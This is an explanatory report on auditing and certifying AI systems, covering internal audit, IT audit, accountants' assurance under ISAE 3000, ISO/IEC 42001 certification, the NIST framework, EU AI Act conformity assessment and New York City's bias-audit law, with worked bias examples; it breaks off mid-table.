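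In 2026 the IIA added four questionnaires, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) called a recent addition in August. According to the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, they serve different people:

| Who uses it | What they assess |
|---|---|
| Audit committee | Whether internal audit's plan covers AI adequately |
| Risk managers | How well management identifies and handles AI risks |
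| Internal auditors | How well the board oversees AI |
| Internal auditors | How management handles and reports AI risks |

The audit committee is normally part of the board, so the board and its auditors now have questions to ask each other. This is a useful check, though an internal auditor needs some courage to tell the board that its oversight is weak. Only IIA members can download the questionnaires, so it is harder for outsiders to know what an internal audit that used them was based on.

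### What ISACA supplies to IT auditors

ISACA, the international association of IT auditors, publishes general standards in a document called ITAF. They cover the auditor's independence and competence, how the work is planned and performed, and the report. Like ISO's auditing guidelines, they set out how to audit, but the auditor has to find the criteria elsewhere.

IT auditors often take their criteria from COBIT, ISACA's framework for governing an organisation's technology. The 2019 edition has 40 objectives, five for the governing body and 35 for management. Several apply to AI with little adjustment. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, an auditor can use the objective on vendors to examine the purchase, and the one on IT changes to check whether the bank tests each new version before staff use it. None of the 40 is specifically about fairness to the people a system is used to assess.

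ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018, explained how to apply COBIT to AI. Corporate Compliance Insights judged this approach more granular and technical than the IIA's. ISACA conceded that organisations were unlikely to manage AI as maturely as the rest of their IT, so auditors would have to adapt COBIT.

In *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit*, Piazzi (2024), an ISACA member, proposed a more direct method with four stages. The auditor first lists all the organisation's AI models, uses a risk assessment to choose which to examine, and assembles a team with the right skills. The team next examines how the organisation manages its data, and then checks the model for fairness, explainability, reliability, security and privacy. Finally, the team reports the gaps and recommends remedies. Piazzi admitted that there was no universal method for an AI audit and that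 auditors' criteria might differ.

#### A qualification in AI audit

In 2025 ISACA launched a qualification called Advanced in AI Audit. It is open to holders of ISACA's qualification for IT auditors and, according to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, to qualified internal auditors and accountants whose work focuses on IT audit or advice. It is one of the few AI standards that the three professions share.

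The exam has 90 questions. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that reviews such qualifications, the operation of AI systems accounts for 46% of the exam, governance and risk for 33%, and audit tools and techniques for 21%. That leaves about 19 questions on how to audit AI, though candidates already hold an audit or accounting qualification.

ISACA says in a brochure that candidates for its AI audit qualification need "some technical experience with AI systems". But the steps it lists for obtaining the qualification are to hold an existing professional title, pass the exam, pay a fee and accept a code of ethics. A holder has shown knowledge of AI but may never have tested a model, so a company hiring an AI auditor should ask about both knowledge and testing experience.

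### How accountants report under ISAE 3000

Accountants examine AI under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance other than financial audits. In many countries they work under national versions, such as Austria's *KFS/PG 13*, from the Kammer der Steuerberater:innen und Wirtschaftsprüfer:innen.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag claims that may be fraudulent. The insurer states that from January to June a member of staff reviewed every flagged claim before the insurer refused to pay. It also states that the share of honest claims flagged never differed by more than three percentage points between age groups. The insurer hires an accountant to report on this statement to the brokers who sell its policies.

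#### Accepting the work

The accountant must first decide whether to take the job. The firm has to be independent of the insurer, so it generally can't report on a model it helped build. The accountant must also expect to get enough evidence, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. If the insurer refused access to its claims records, or seemed to want only the firm's name in an advertisement, the accountant should decline.

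The partner who signs the report needs to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. A data scientist can help with the testing, but the accountant remains responsible for the result.

#### Judging the criteria

Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different accountants would apply them with reasonably consistent results, so a bare claim that a model is fair does not qualify.

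The insurer's limit of three percentage points is much better on this count but may fail on others. The criteria would not be neutral if the insurer had tried several age groupings and picked the one with the smallest gap. They might be incomplete if brokers also needed to know about differences between ethnic groups.

Accountants can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from a recognised body that consulted openly. Criteria written by the company need closer scrutiny. Few recognised bodies have issued measurable criteria for AI, so much of the extra work in an AI engagement comes from scrutinising the company's own.

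#### Setting materiality

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. To judge this in a financial audit, the accountant usually starts with a sum of money, such as a percentage of profit. The insurer's statement has no such starting point.

The accountant has to consider who was affected by missed reviews as well as how many people were. Suppose the model flagged 10,000 claims and nobody reviewed 20 of them (0.2%). The brokers might not care if the 20 were scattered at random, but they probably would if all 20 came from customers over 80 whom the insurer then refused to pay.

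*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023) suggests a method borrowed from sustainability reporting, where companies ask the people affected which topics matter most to them. In a mock audit of Public Eye, a system that monitors crowds in Amsterdam, Sewandono took the position of the people being monitored and chose questions about privacy, transparency and fairness. City officials who use the system to manage crowds might have put accuracy first. Because the choice of whom to ask shapes the audit, the auditor should disclose that choice.

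#### Gathering evidence

For reasonable assurance, the accountant learns how the insurer's controls work, identifies where the statement is most likely to be wrong, and tests those points. This could mean sampling flagged claims, tracing each to a dated record of the review, and recalculating the error rates. The accountant would also confirm which version of the model was running each month. For limited assurance, the accountant would rely more on enquiries and comparisons, but would have to do further work if something looked wrong.

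Some of this evidence is less reliable than it looks, because the insurer counts a flag as wrong only if its reviewer decides that the claim was honest. A reviewer who always agrees with the model will make it appear more accurate. The accountant could ask a second person to judge a sample of claims without seeing whether the model flagged them.

#### Giving a conclusion

If the evidence supports the statement, the accountant gives an unmodified conclusion. If the review records for February were lost but everything else was in order, the conclusion would probably be qualified, meaning that the statement holds except for that gap. If most of the records were missing, the accountant would decline to give a conclusion. If the statement has serious errors throughout, the accountant gives an adverse conclusion.

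The report also identifies the criteria, describes the work done and explains any significant limitations. A careful broker can see from it that the accountant looked at age from January to June, but did not examine ethnicity or the month of July.

### The German standard and the Dutch principles

Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, has turned this general procedure into a standard for AI, IDW PS 861 of March 2023. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), the accountant assesses ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) lists the five parts into which the standard divides an AI system:

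| Part of the system | Examples of what a company should have in place |
|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | Documented responsibilities; a signal when a person needs to step in |
| Data | Rules on where data come from and whether they suit the purpose |
| Algorithms and models | Testing and approval of manual changes made while the model learns |
| Application | Release of authorised and verified versions only |
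| IT infrastructure | Access controls, backups and protection against malware |

IDW PS 861 gives accountants a common structure, which ISAE 3000 alone does not. Its weakness is that the accountant starts from the company's own description of the system. If an employer describes a tool as sorting job applications, and managers also use it to choose whom to dismiss, an accountant who keeps to the description may never examine the more harmful use. Completeness is one of the general tests for criteria, so the accountant should ask about other uses, but must know the business well enough to do so. Rödl & Partner sells audits under the standard and recommends them to companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, though an audit report does not itself satisfy that law.

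In the Netherlands, accountants and IT auditors divide the task. *AI in control*, a 2024 guide from the Dutch accountants' institute (NBA), warns that it will not make an accountant expert enough to give an opinion on an organisation's control of AI. It refers readers to a more technical framework, *Guiding Principles Trustworthy AI Investigations*, by NOREA, the professional association of IT auditors (van der Harst and van Langen, *The IT Reporting Initiative in the Netherlands*, 2024). Sewandono counted NOREA's principles among fourteen frameworks for auditing AI, and found that those from auditing and regulatory organisations tended to be the most extensive.

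The NBA's warning is unusually frank for a professional body whose members could earn fees from the work. It also suggests a practical way to divide the tasks: IT auditors test the system, and an accountant decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Independence, duties and readers

| | Internal auditors | IT auditors | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The organisation they examine | The organisation or an outside firm | An outside firm |
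| Independent of | The teams they audit, but not the employer | Depends on the employer | The organisation they examine |
| Main duty | Help the board oversee risks and controls | Assess technology and the controls around it | Give a conclusion that others can rely on |
| Usual readers | Board and senior managers | Managers, clients or other auditors | The users for whom the report is meant |
| Usual result | Findings and recommendations | Findings, or evidence for another auditor's report | A formal conclusion |

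An internal auditor who finds a biased model can usually tell only the board and senior managers, who may fix it quietly or ignore it. An accountant can refuse to give a clean conclusion, and readers who expected one will notice. But the client decides whether to commission the report and normally proposes what it will cover. The AI auditors Sewandono interviewed at a Dutch accountancy firm said clients mainly wanted assurance to manage their reputation and their relations with stakeholders. Such clients have reason to choose a subject on which they expect to do well.

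The professions also depend on one another. An internal auditor may rely on an accountant's report about a supplier, and the accountant may have relied on an IT auditor to test the supplier's systems. The model may go unexamined if each of them assumes that someone else examined it.

### Is financial audit a sound model for AI?

A financial auditor checks accounts that the company prepared under detailed accounting standards, which define terms such as revenue and debt. Supporters of AI auditing often cite financial audit as proof that outside checks can work, but the comparison is weakest here because AI auditors have no equivalent standards. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the obstacles to AI auditing, along with conflicts between the principles in existing frameworks.

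The choice of metric can decide the result. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 500 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those 700 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it passes a test that compares error rates. But it approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so it fails a test that requires similar approval rates. Two competent accountants could apply different criteria to the same model and truthfully reach opposite conclusions.

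The auditors Sewandono interviewed at one firm in 2023 assembled their questions from several frameworks for each client, and had trouble combining them and deciding which were relevant. Later frameworks have mostly added more questions to choose from.

Auditing is possible without common rules. Company auditors worked for most of a century after 1844 before professional bodies began to issue accounting standards. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* argues that auditors can already examine AI effectively with a structured, risk-based approach, without waiting for the European standard on AI auditing. This seems right for an audit of a single company, if readers of the report can see the criteria. But it does not help a customer compare two companies, and making such comparisons possible is much of the value of audited accounts.

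Financial and AI auditors also rely on different evidence. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but most records of how an AI system behaved come from the company that runs it. However, an AI auditor with access can often run the same model again on new cases, while a financial auditor can't repeat last year's sales. Audited accounts describe a period that has ended, whereas readers of an AI report usually want to know about the system they will use next month, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

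The shortage of technical skill is serious, but auditors have faced similar shortages before. Financial auditors are rarely experts in pensions or property, so they use actuaries and valuers, and they learn enough to question the answers. IIA Spain's *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* cites a similar IIA rule, that the audit team must collectively have the necessary skills or obtain them. But actuaries have their own exams and professional standards, which help an auditor judge their work. Most people who test AI models have neither, so an accountant who can't follow the tests has little basis for trusting the tester.

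Accountants can therefore apply their procedure to AI now, most safely to factual statements about controls, such as whether someone reviewed each refused claim. Statements that a system is fair or safe need an agreed measure first. Companies would also need a standard way to describe their AI, so that auditors could check comparable descriptions. Van der Harst and van Langen describe an initiative that NOREA has begun for organisations to report on their IT in general in a standardised form, because a financial audit cannot fully meet the need for such information.

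## What do international standards require, and what does a certificate show?

Auditors have an agreed standard for judging how an organisation runs its AI work, but accountants have none for judging whether an AI model is fair or safe. The auditors' standard is *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets out requirements for an AI management system that any organisation providing or using AI can adopt. To show that it meets these requirements, a company can pay a certification body, or certifier, to audit it and issue a certificate.

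### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's standards on quality and information security use the same clause headings, so a company that already meets one of them can extend its existing procedures to AI.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example at a company that sells hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the system covers and whose needs matter | Include job applicants as well as employers |
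| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name a director who reports on the system |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives | Decide how large a gap in selection rates is acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Keep evidence that testers know how to measure bias |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess the tool before a major change |
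| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit internally, hold management reviews | Show senior managers the test results and audit findings |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Find out why a release went out untested |

Clause 6 requires two kinds of assessment. In the risk assessment, the company looks for anything that could help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates the consequences and, where it can, the likelihood, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The impact assessment covers what the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society in the setting where people will use it. A tool that unfairly rejects older applicants may look like a small risk to its seller if few of them complain, but it is serious for the applicants. The company must therefore consider the impact assessment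 when it assesses risk.

The company, rather than ISO, sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and a manager it has designated approves any risk that remains once the controls are in place.

#### The 38 controls

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, reproduces them in full.

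| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
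| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report harm |
| Use of AI | 3 | Make sure people use a system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what |

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts nine control objectives, as is common. The standard's text has ten, because the life-cycle area has two.

A second annex gives guidance on each control. It suggests, for example, that a company record known or potential bias in its data and consider fairness when it assesses effects on people. It gives no way to measure bias and sets no limit on it, and a company can ignore the guidance without explaining why.

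#### The Statement of Applicability

A company first works out which controls its risks require, then compares them with the 38 in Annex A to see whether it has missed any. It need not adopt all 38, and it adds controls of its own if necessary. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

Two companies can hold the same certificate and operate quite different controls. For example, a retailer that buys a finished chatbot and trains no models itself could reasonably exclude the control on preparing data. A company that trains its own hiring model would struggle to justify the same exclusion, and an auditor should challenge it.

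### How a company becomes certified

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants a certificate. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, sets out the rules for each step of certification.

The company first applies to a certifier and proposes a scope, meaning the activities and sites the certificate will cover. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company couldn't leave out the team that trains the ranking model, although it could probably leave out an unrelated product.

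Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides the auditors can't do their job without it, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. Otherwise, the company may obtain a certificate without showing its code or data to anyone outside.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff follow that design by interviewing them, watching them work and examining records. At the hiring company, they might choose three of the past year's releases and ask for the impact assessment, test results and approval for each.

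Auditors record any requirement that the company has not met as a nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it undermines the management system's ability to achieve its purpose, as a complete lack of impact assessments would. A missing signature on one test report would probably be minor. Before the certifier can issue a certificate, the company has to correct any major nonconformity and the certifier has to verify the correction. If the certifier can't verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it.

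Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit of representative parts of the system. The first must take place within 12 months of the decision. Before the certificate expires, the auditors carry out a renewal audit. The company must also promptly report changes that could affect the system, such as a new owner or the loss of key technical staff.

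Customers see much less than the certifier does, because the audit report goes to the company and the certifier normally keeps its findings confidential. Customers should therefore ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability, which show what the certificate covers and which controls the company left out. NABCB's checklist requires certifiers to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, but it does not require them to publish a list of clients, so it is hard to establish how many companies hold a certificate.

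### Rules for the certifiers

ISO already had general rules for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 it supplemented them with ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006. Four standards therefore bear on a single certificate:

| Standard | Subject | Who must follow it |
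|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | A company that wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification of management systems in general | Certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification of AI management systems | Certifiers that work on AI |
| ISO 19011 | How to audit a management system | Nobody, because it is guidance |

ISO 19011 contains ISO's auditing guidelines, which a company's internal auditors can use for the audits that clause 9 requires. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers' auditors are referred to the same guidelines for the principles of auditing, and newly trained auditors are expected to be able to apply them.

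#### Competence

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least a year of experience related to AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have experience from at least ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand technologies such as machine learning and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

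These are modest requirements for someone who may have to judge whether a bias test is any good. An information security specialist with one year of AI-related work could meet the experience requirement. Until the end of 2027, prospective team leaders may also substitute three information security audits for the three AI audits they would otherwise need.

#### Independence

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Its auditors can point out a weakness but must leave the solution to the company. Staff who have advised a company on its management system must normally wait two years before auditing it. The company still pays the certifier, so these rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

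#### Audit time

An auditor with too little time will tend to check only that documents exist. ISO therefore includes a mandatory annex on calculating audit time. The certifier can divide the total among its auditors but can't reduce it, and must allow extra time to evaluate corrections where necessary. The general rules for certifiers require the calculation to reflect the company's complexity, sites, outsourcing and product risks.

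In the older scheme for information security, certifiers base their calculation of audit time on the number of people working under the organisation's control, according to European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018). Headcount alone would be a poor guide to audit time for AI, because five people can run a model that ranks a million applicants.

### When a certified company releases a biased model

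Suppose the hiring company obtains its certificate in March. Its own procedure requires a bias test before every release, and a new version of the model passes if the shortlisting rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. In June the company tests a new version on past applications for office jobs. The model shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, so the company releases the new version.

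An employer then uses it to fill warehouse jobs. It shortlists 30% of men but 15% of equally qualified women, so the ratio falls to 50%.

The certificate was accurate when the certifier issued it, but it supported fewer claims than a customer might have assumed:

| Claim | Did the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| The company had a procedure for testing models before release | Yes, as of the audit |
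| Staff followed the procedure for the releases that auditors sampled | Yes |
| Staff followed it for every release | No, because the auditors saw only a sample |
| The 80% threshold is fair | No, because the company chose it |
| The June version is unbiased | No, because the auditors did not test it |
| The company complies with employment law | No |

Auditors check that the management system helps the company meet its legal obligations, but NABCB's checklist describes such an audit as "not a legal compliance audit". CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO's text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but this alone does not mean that certified companies are presumed to comply with EU law.

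The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. The company also can't advertise the certificate in a way that implies the certifier approved the hiring tool. It can say "our AI management system is certified" if the scope is clear, but "our certified AI" is misleading.

Whether the company has breached ISO/IEC 42001 depends on how it came to release the biased version. If it knew that employers used the tool to hire warehouse staff, its impact assessment should have covered that use. An auditor could record a nonconformity at the next surveillance visit, but would have to question the choice of test data rather than only check for the signed test report.

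If staff had instead skipped the test, that would be a clear nonconformity, but the auditors might still miss it. If they choose three of the year's 12 releases at random, they have only a one-in-four chance of picking the untested version.

It is also possible that the company measured the gap and a manager accepted it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires someone to approve the remaining risk but puts no limit on it. If the gap is within the company's own criteria and breaks no law, the company may be able to keep its certificate while selling a tool it knows is biased. This is the most serious limit on what a certificate proves, because even a perfect audit would not remove it.

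### Assessing the system itself

An employer that wants to know whether the model is biased needs an assessment of the model. IEEE, the international engineers' association, offers one through its CertifAIEd scheme, in which assessors examine a particular AI system against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

An accountant can also report on a particular system under ISAE 3000. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of a claim that selection rates are balanced between groups within a defined tolerance. An accountant who examined that claim for the June version, using applications for warehouse jobs, would have found the gap. One who examined only office jobs would have missed it, as the company did, so a buyer has to read the scope of a system assessment as carefully as that of a certificate.

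The EU already requires independent audits of very large online platforms, which cover their recommendation and moderation algorithms. Brown reports that the big accountancy firms could handle the procedural questions but had few criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own. AI models can also give different answers to the same question, and auditors have no settled rule for how many answers to sample. Brown's company, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors and so has a commercial interest in this kind of work, which makes the admission about missing criteria more credible.

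The two kinds of assessment can share evidence. According to ISO, a scheme that certifies AI products can use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The product assessor could then spend more time on the model.

### Does certification reward paperwork?

Brown values management system audits but argues that they would not catch a biased hiring model released by a company with excellent documentation. The wording of Annex A gives some support to this criticism. Of its 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and several of those require little else. The control on verification, for instance, requires a company to define and document its testing measures and specify criteria for using them, so a company could satisfy it with a weak test that it described well.

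Documentation is still useful, because an auditor can't find out what happened months earlier unless somebody wrote it down. Some of the controls also require results. For example, the company must make sure that its data meet its own quality requirements, and that a system meets the appropriate requirements before people start using it.

A better reply is that auditing the management system also provides evidence about future releases. If the hiring company issues a new version every month, an assessment of the January version is weak evidence about the 11 that follow. Under a working management system, the company tests all 12. When one fails, it has to look for the cause and check whether its other products have the same fault. Testing a model also doesn't show whether the company reads complaints from rejected applicants, whereas an auditor of the management system can ask to see them.

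This reply is persuasive only if the company's procedures are good. A company with a poor bias test can run it 12 times a year and pass every audit. Certification is therefore better evidence that a company works consistently than that its products are sound. Data showing that certified companies have fewer failures than similar uncertified ones would make the case for certification much stronger. For now, an employer choosing a hiring tool would do well to ask for both the certificate and a recent test of the version on sale, run on the kind of applicants the employer expects.

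### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework is as well known as ISO/IEC 42001 but offers no certificate. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories across the framework's four functions.

| Function | Purpose | Example of a subcategory |
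|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities for managing risk | Keep an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | Understand a system's purpose, setting and possible effects | Document the intended purposes |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Evaluate fairness and bias |
| Manage | Decide how to deal with the risks, and act | Decide whether the project should go ahead |

An organisation is supposed to return to the functions throughout a system's life, not complete them once in sequence. The aim is trustworthy AI, and Dhiman lists the seven characteristics NIST gives for it. A system should give valid and reliable results, be safe, and withstand attacks and faults. Its makers should be open about it and accountable for it, and people should be able to understand its results. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check.

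The subcategories describe outcomes, and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. An auditor can turn an outcome into a criterion. In subcategory Govern 1.6, for example, NIST calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities. The auditor could compare the inventory with purchase records and interviews in each department. This would expose the kind of gap that GAO found at the IRS.

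The auditor would still have to decide how many missing systems amount to a failure, because NIST sets no pass mark. The framework also does not specify who should carry out an audit, what evidence they need or how they should report. A company that describes itself as "NIST compliant" is giving its own opinion or that of a firm it hired. The reader needs to know which subcategories the company or firm checked and how.

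Colorado's original AI Act nevertheless recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a company's legal defence, according to Dhiman, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile to its 2023 framework. The profile identifies 12 areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests more than 200 actions linked to the framework's four functions. Dhiman reports that NIST was also revising the main framework in mid-2026. Auditors who take their criteria from the framework should state which edition they used, since a company could satisfy the 2023 text but not its replacement.

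## Which audits of AI products and uses does the law require?

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 are binding. From December 2027, a company must show that a new AI system for a high-risk use meets the Act's requirements before selling it in the EU, though for most of these uses the company checks the system itself. New York City already requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have an outside auditor carry out one narrow statistical test.

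### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The provider, normally the company that develops and sells the system, must assess it. The Act treats two kinds of system as high-risk. The first is AI used for a purpose the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness or recognising faces. The second is AI built into a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, where a failure could endanger people.

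The requirements are much the same for both. According to Dhiman, a provider must manage the system's risks, govern its data, document the system, keep logs, and inform the organisations that use it (deployers). People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure. In the conformity assessment, someone checks that the system meets these requirements before it goes on the market.

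#### Which systems need an outside assessor?

The Act's outside assessors, called notified bodies, are independent organisations that member states designate to assess particular kinds of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules for listed uses, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the amended rules for products.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
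|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product's law |

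Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. If these standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead. The standards were still late in July 2026. If neither standards nor specifications exist when the duties begin, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Where the police or immigration and asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

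Article 43 gives notified bodies no role in assessing hiring and education tools, although Verma and colleagues include these tools among the systems that notified bodies evaluate. A company whose hiring model shortlists half as many women as equally qualified men would therefore carry out its own assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

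For a regulated product, one assessment covers both the product and its AI. If the law on that product lets manufacturers assess themselves when they apply harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Omnibus took machinery out of this arrangement. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

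#### How a provider assesses itself

The self-assessment procedure is very short. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider takes three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and maintaining AI, complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
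3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and the way it will monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

None of these steps requires a new test or an assessor independent of the developers, so the result is an audit in the usual sense only if the provider chooses to use an independent assessor. An employee under pressure to release the hiring tool could judge the file complete even if its bias tests covered only office jobs.

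The best argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and remains answerable for it. Authorities can ask for the file later, and a provider that breaks the rules can be fined. Within the European Commission, the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. It can enter business premises in the EU, order a company to explain its system, and appoint independent auditors to help. These powers deter careless assessments only if authorities use them often enough that companies expect to be checked.

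#### What a notified body does

An assessment under the European Commission's *Annex VII* resembles certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but the notified body also examines the AI system. For example, a company that sells software for identifying people in recorded camera footage applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. The declaration stops the company from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

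The notified body first assesses the company's quality management system and gives reasons for its decision. It then studies the technical documentation for the software. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used for training, validation and testing. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the company's.

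Access to the model is harder to get. The notified body must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the model to judge conformity, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the notified body may approve a system without examining the trained model's parameters.

If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. Otherwise it refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again.

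After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the company's quality management system periodically and may run further tests on the software. It gives the company an audit report, which Annex VII does not require anyone to publish. The company must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate.

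A notified body needs the right expertise for each system it assesses. The Omnibus therefore created codes that define what each body may assess, by product or biometric use and by type of technology. For example, image recognition and generative AI have separate codes. Existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products can assess AI in those products for now if they have already shown certain competences. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

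#### The technical file, the declaration and monitoring

The technical documentation, often called the technical file, is the main evidence in either procedure. The provider must write it to show that the system complies and to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

According to Verma and colleagues, after a successful assessment the hiring company would sign a declaration of conformity, put the EU's CE mark on its product and register the tool in an EU database. The declaration makes the company answerable for its claim that the tool complies, but with a hiring tool, a buyer cannot assume that an outsider has checked that claim.

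The file must also contain a plan for monitoring the system after sale. For the hiring tool, the company might specify how often it will collect selection rates from employers and how large a gap in those rates would make it investigate. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. This could be a heavy burden for a system that keeps learning from new data, so the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The exemption is reasonable if the plan limits those changes, because a plan stating only that the model will improve with use gives an assessor almost nothing to judge.

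#### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text confirms the new dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that first sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell the same tool to new customers in 2029 without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

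Most AI companies update their products often, so few of these tools are likely to stay exempt for long. But the exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even when a redesign would make the tool fairer.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law has been in force for much longer, but it covers only software that uses AI or statistical methods and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and that enforcement began on 5 July that year.

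An employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) states that candidates must also be told that the tool is being used. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website.

#### The impact ratio

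The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups, including combinations such as Black women. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 |

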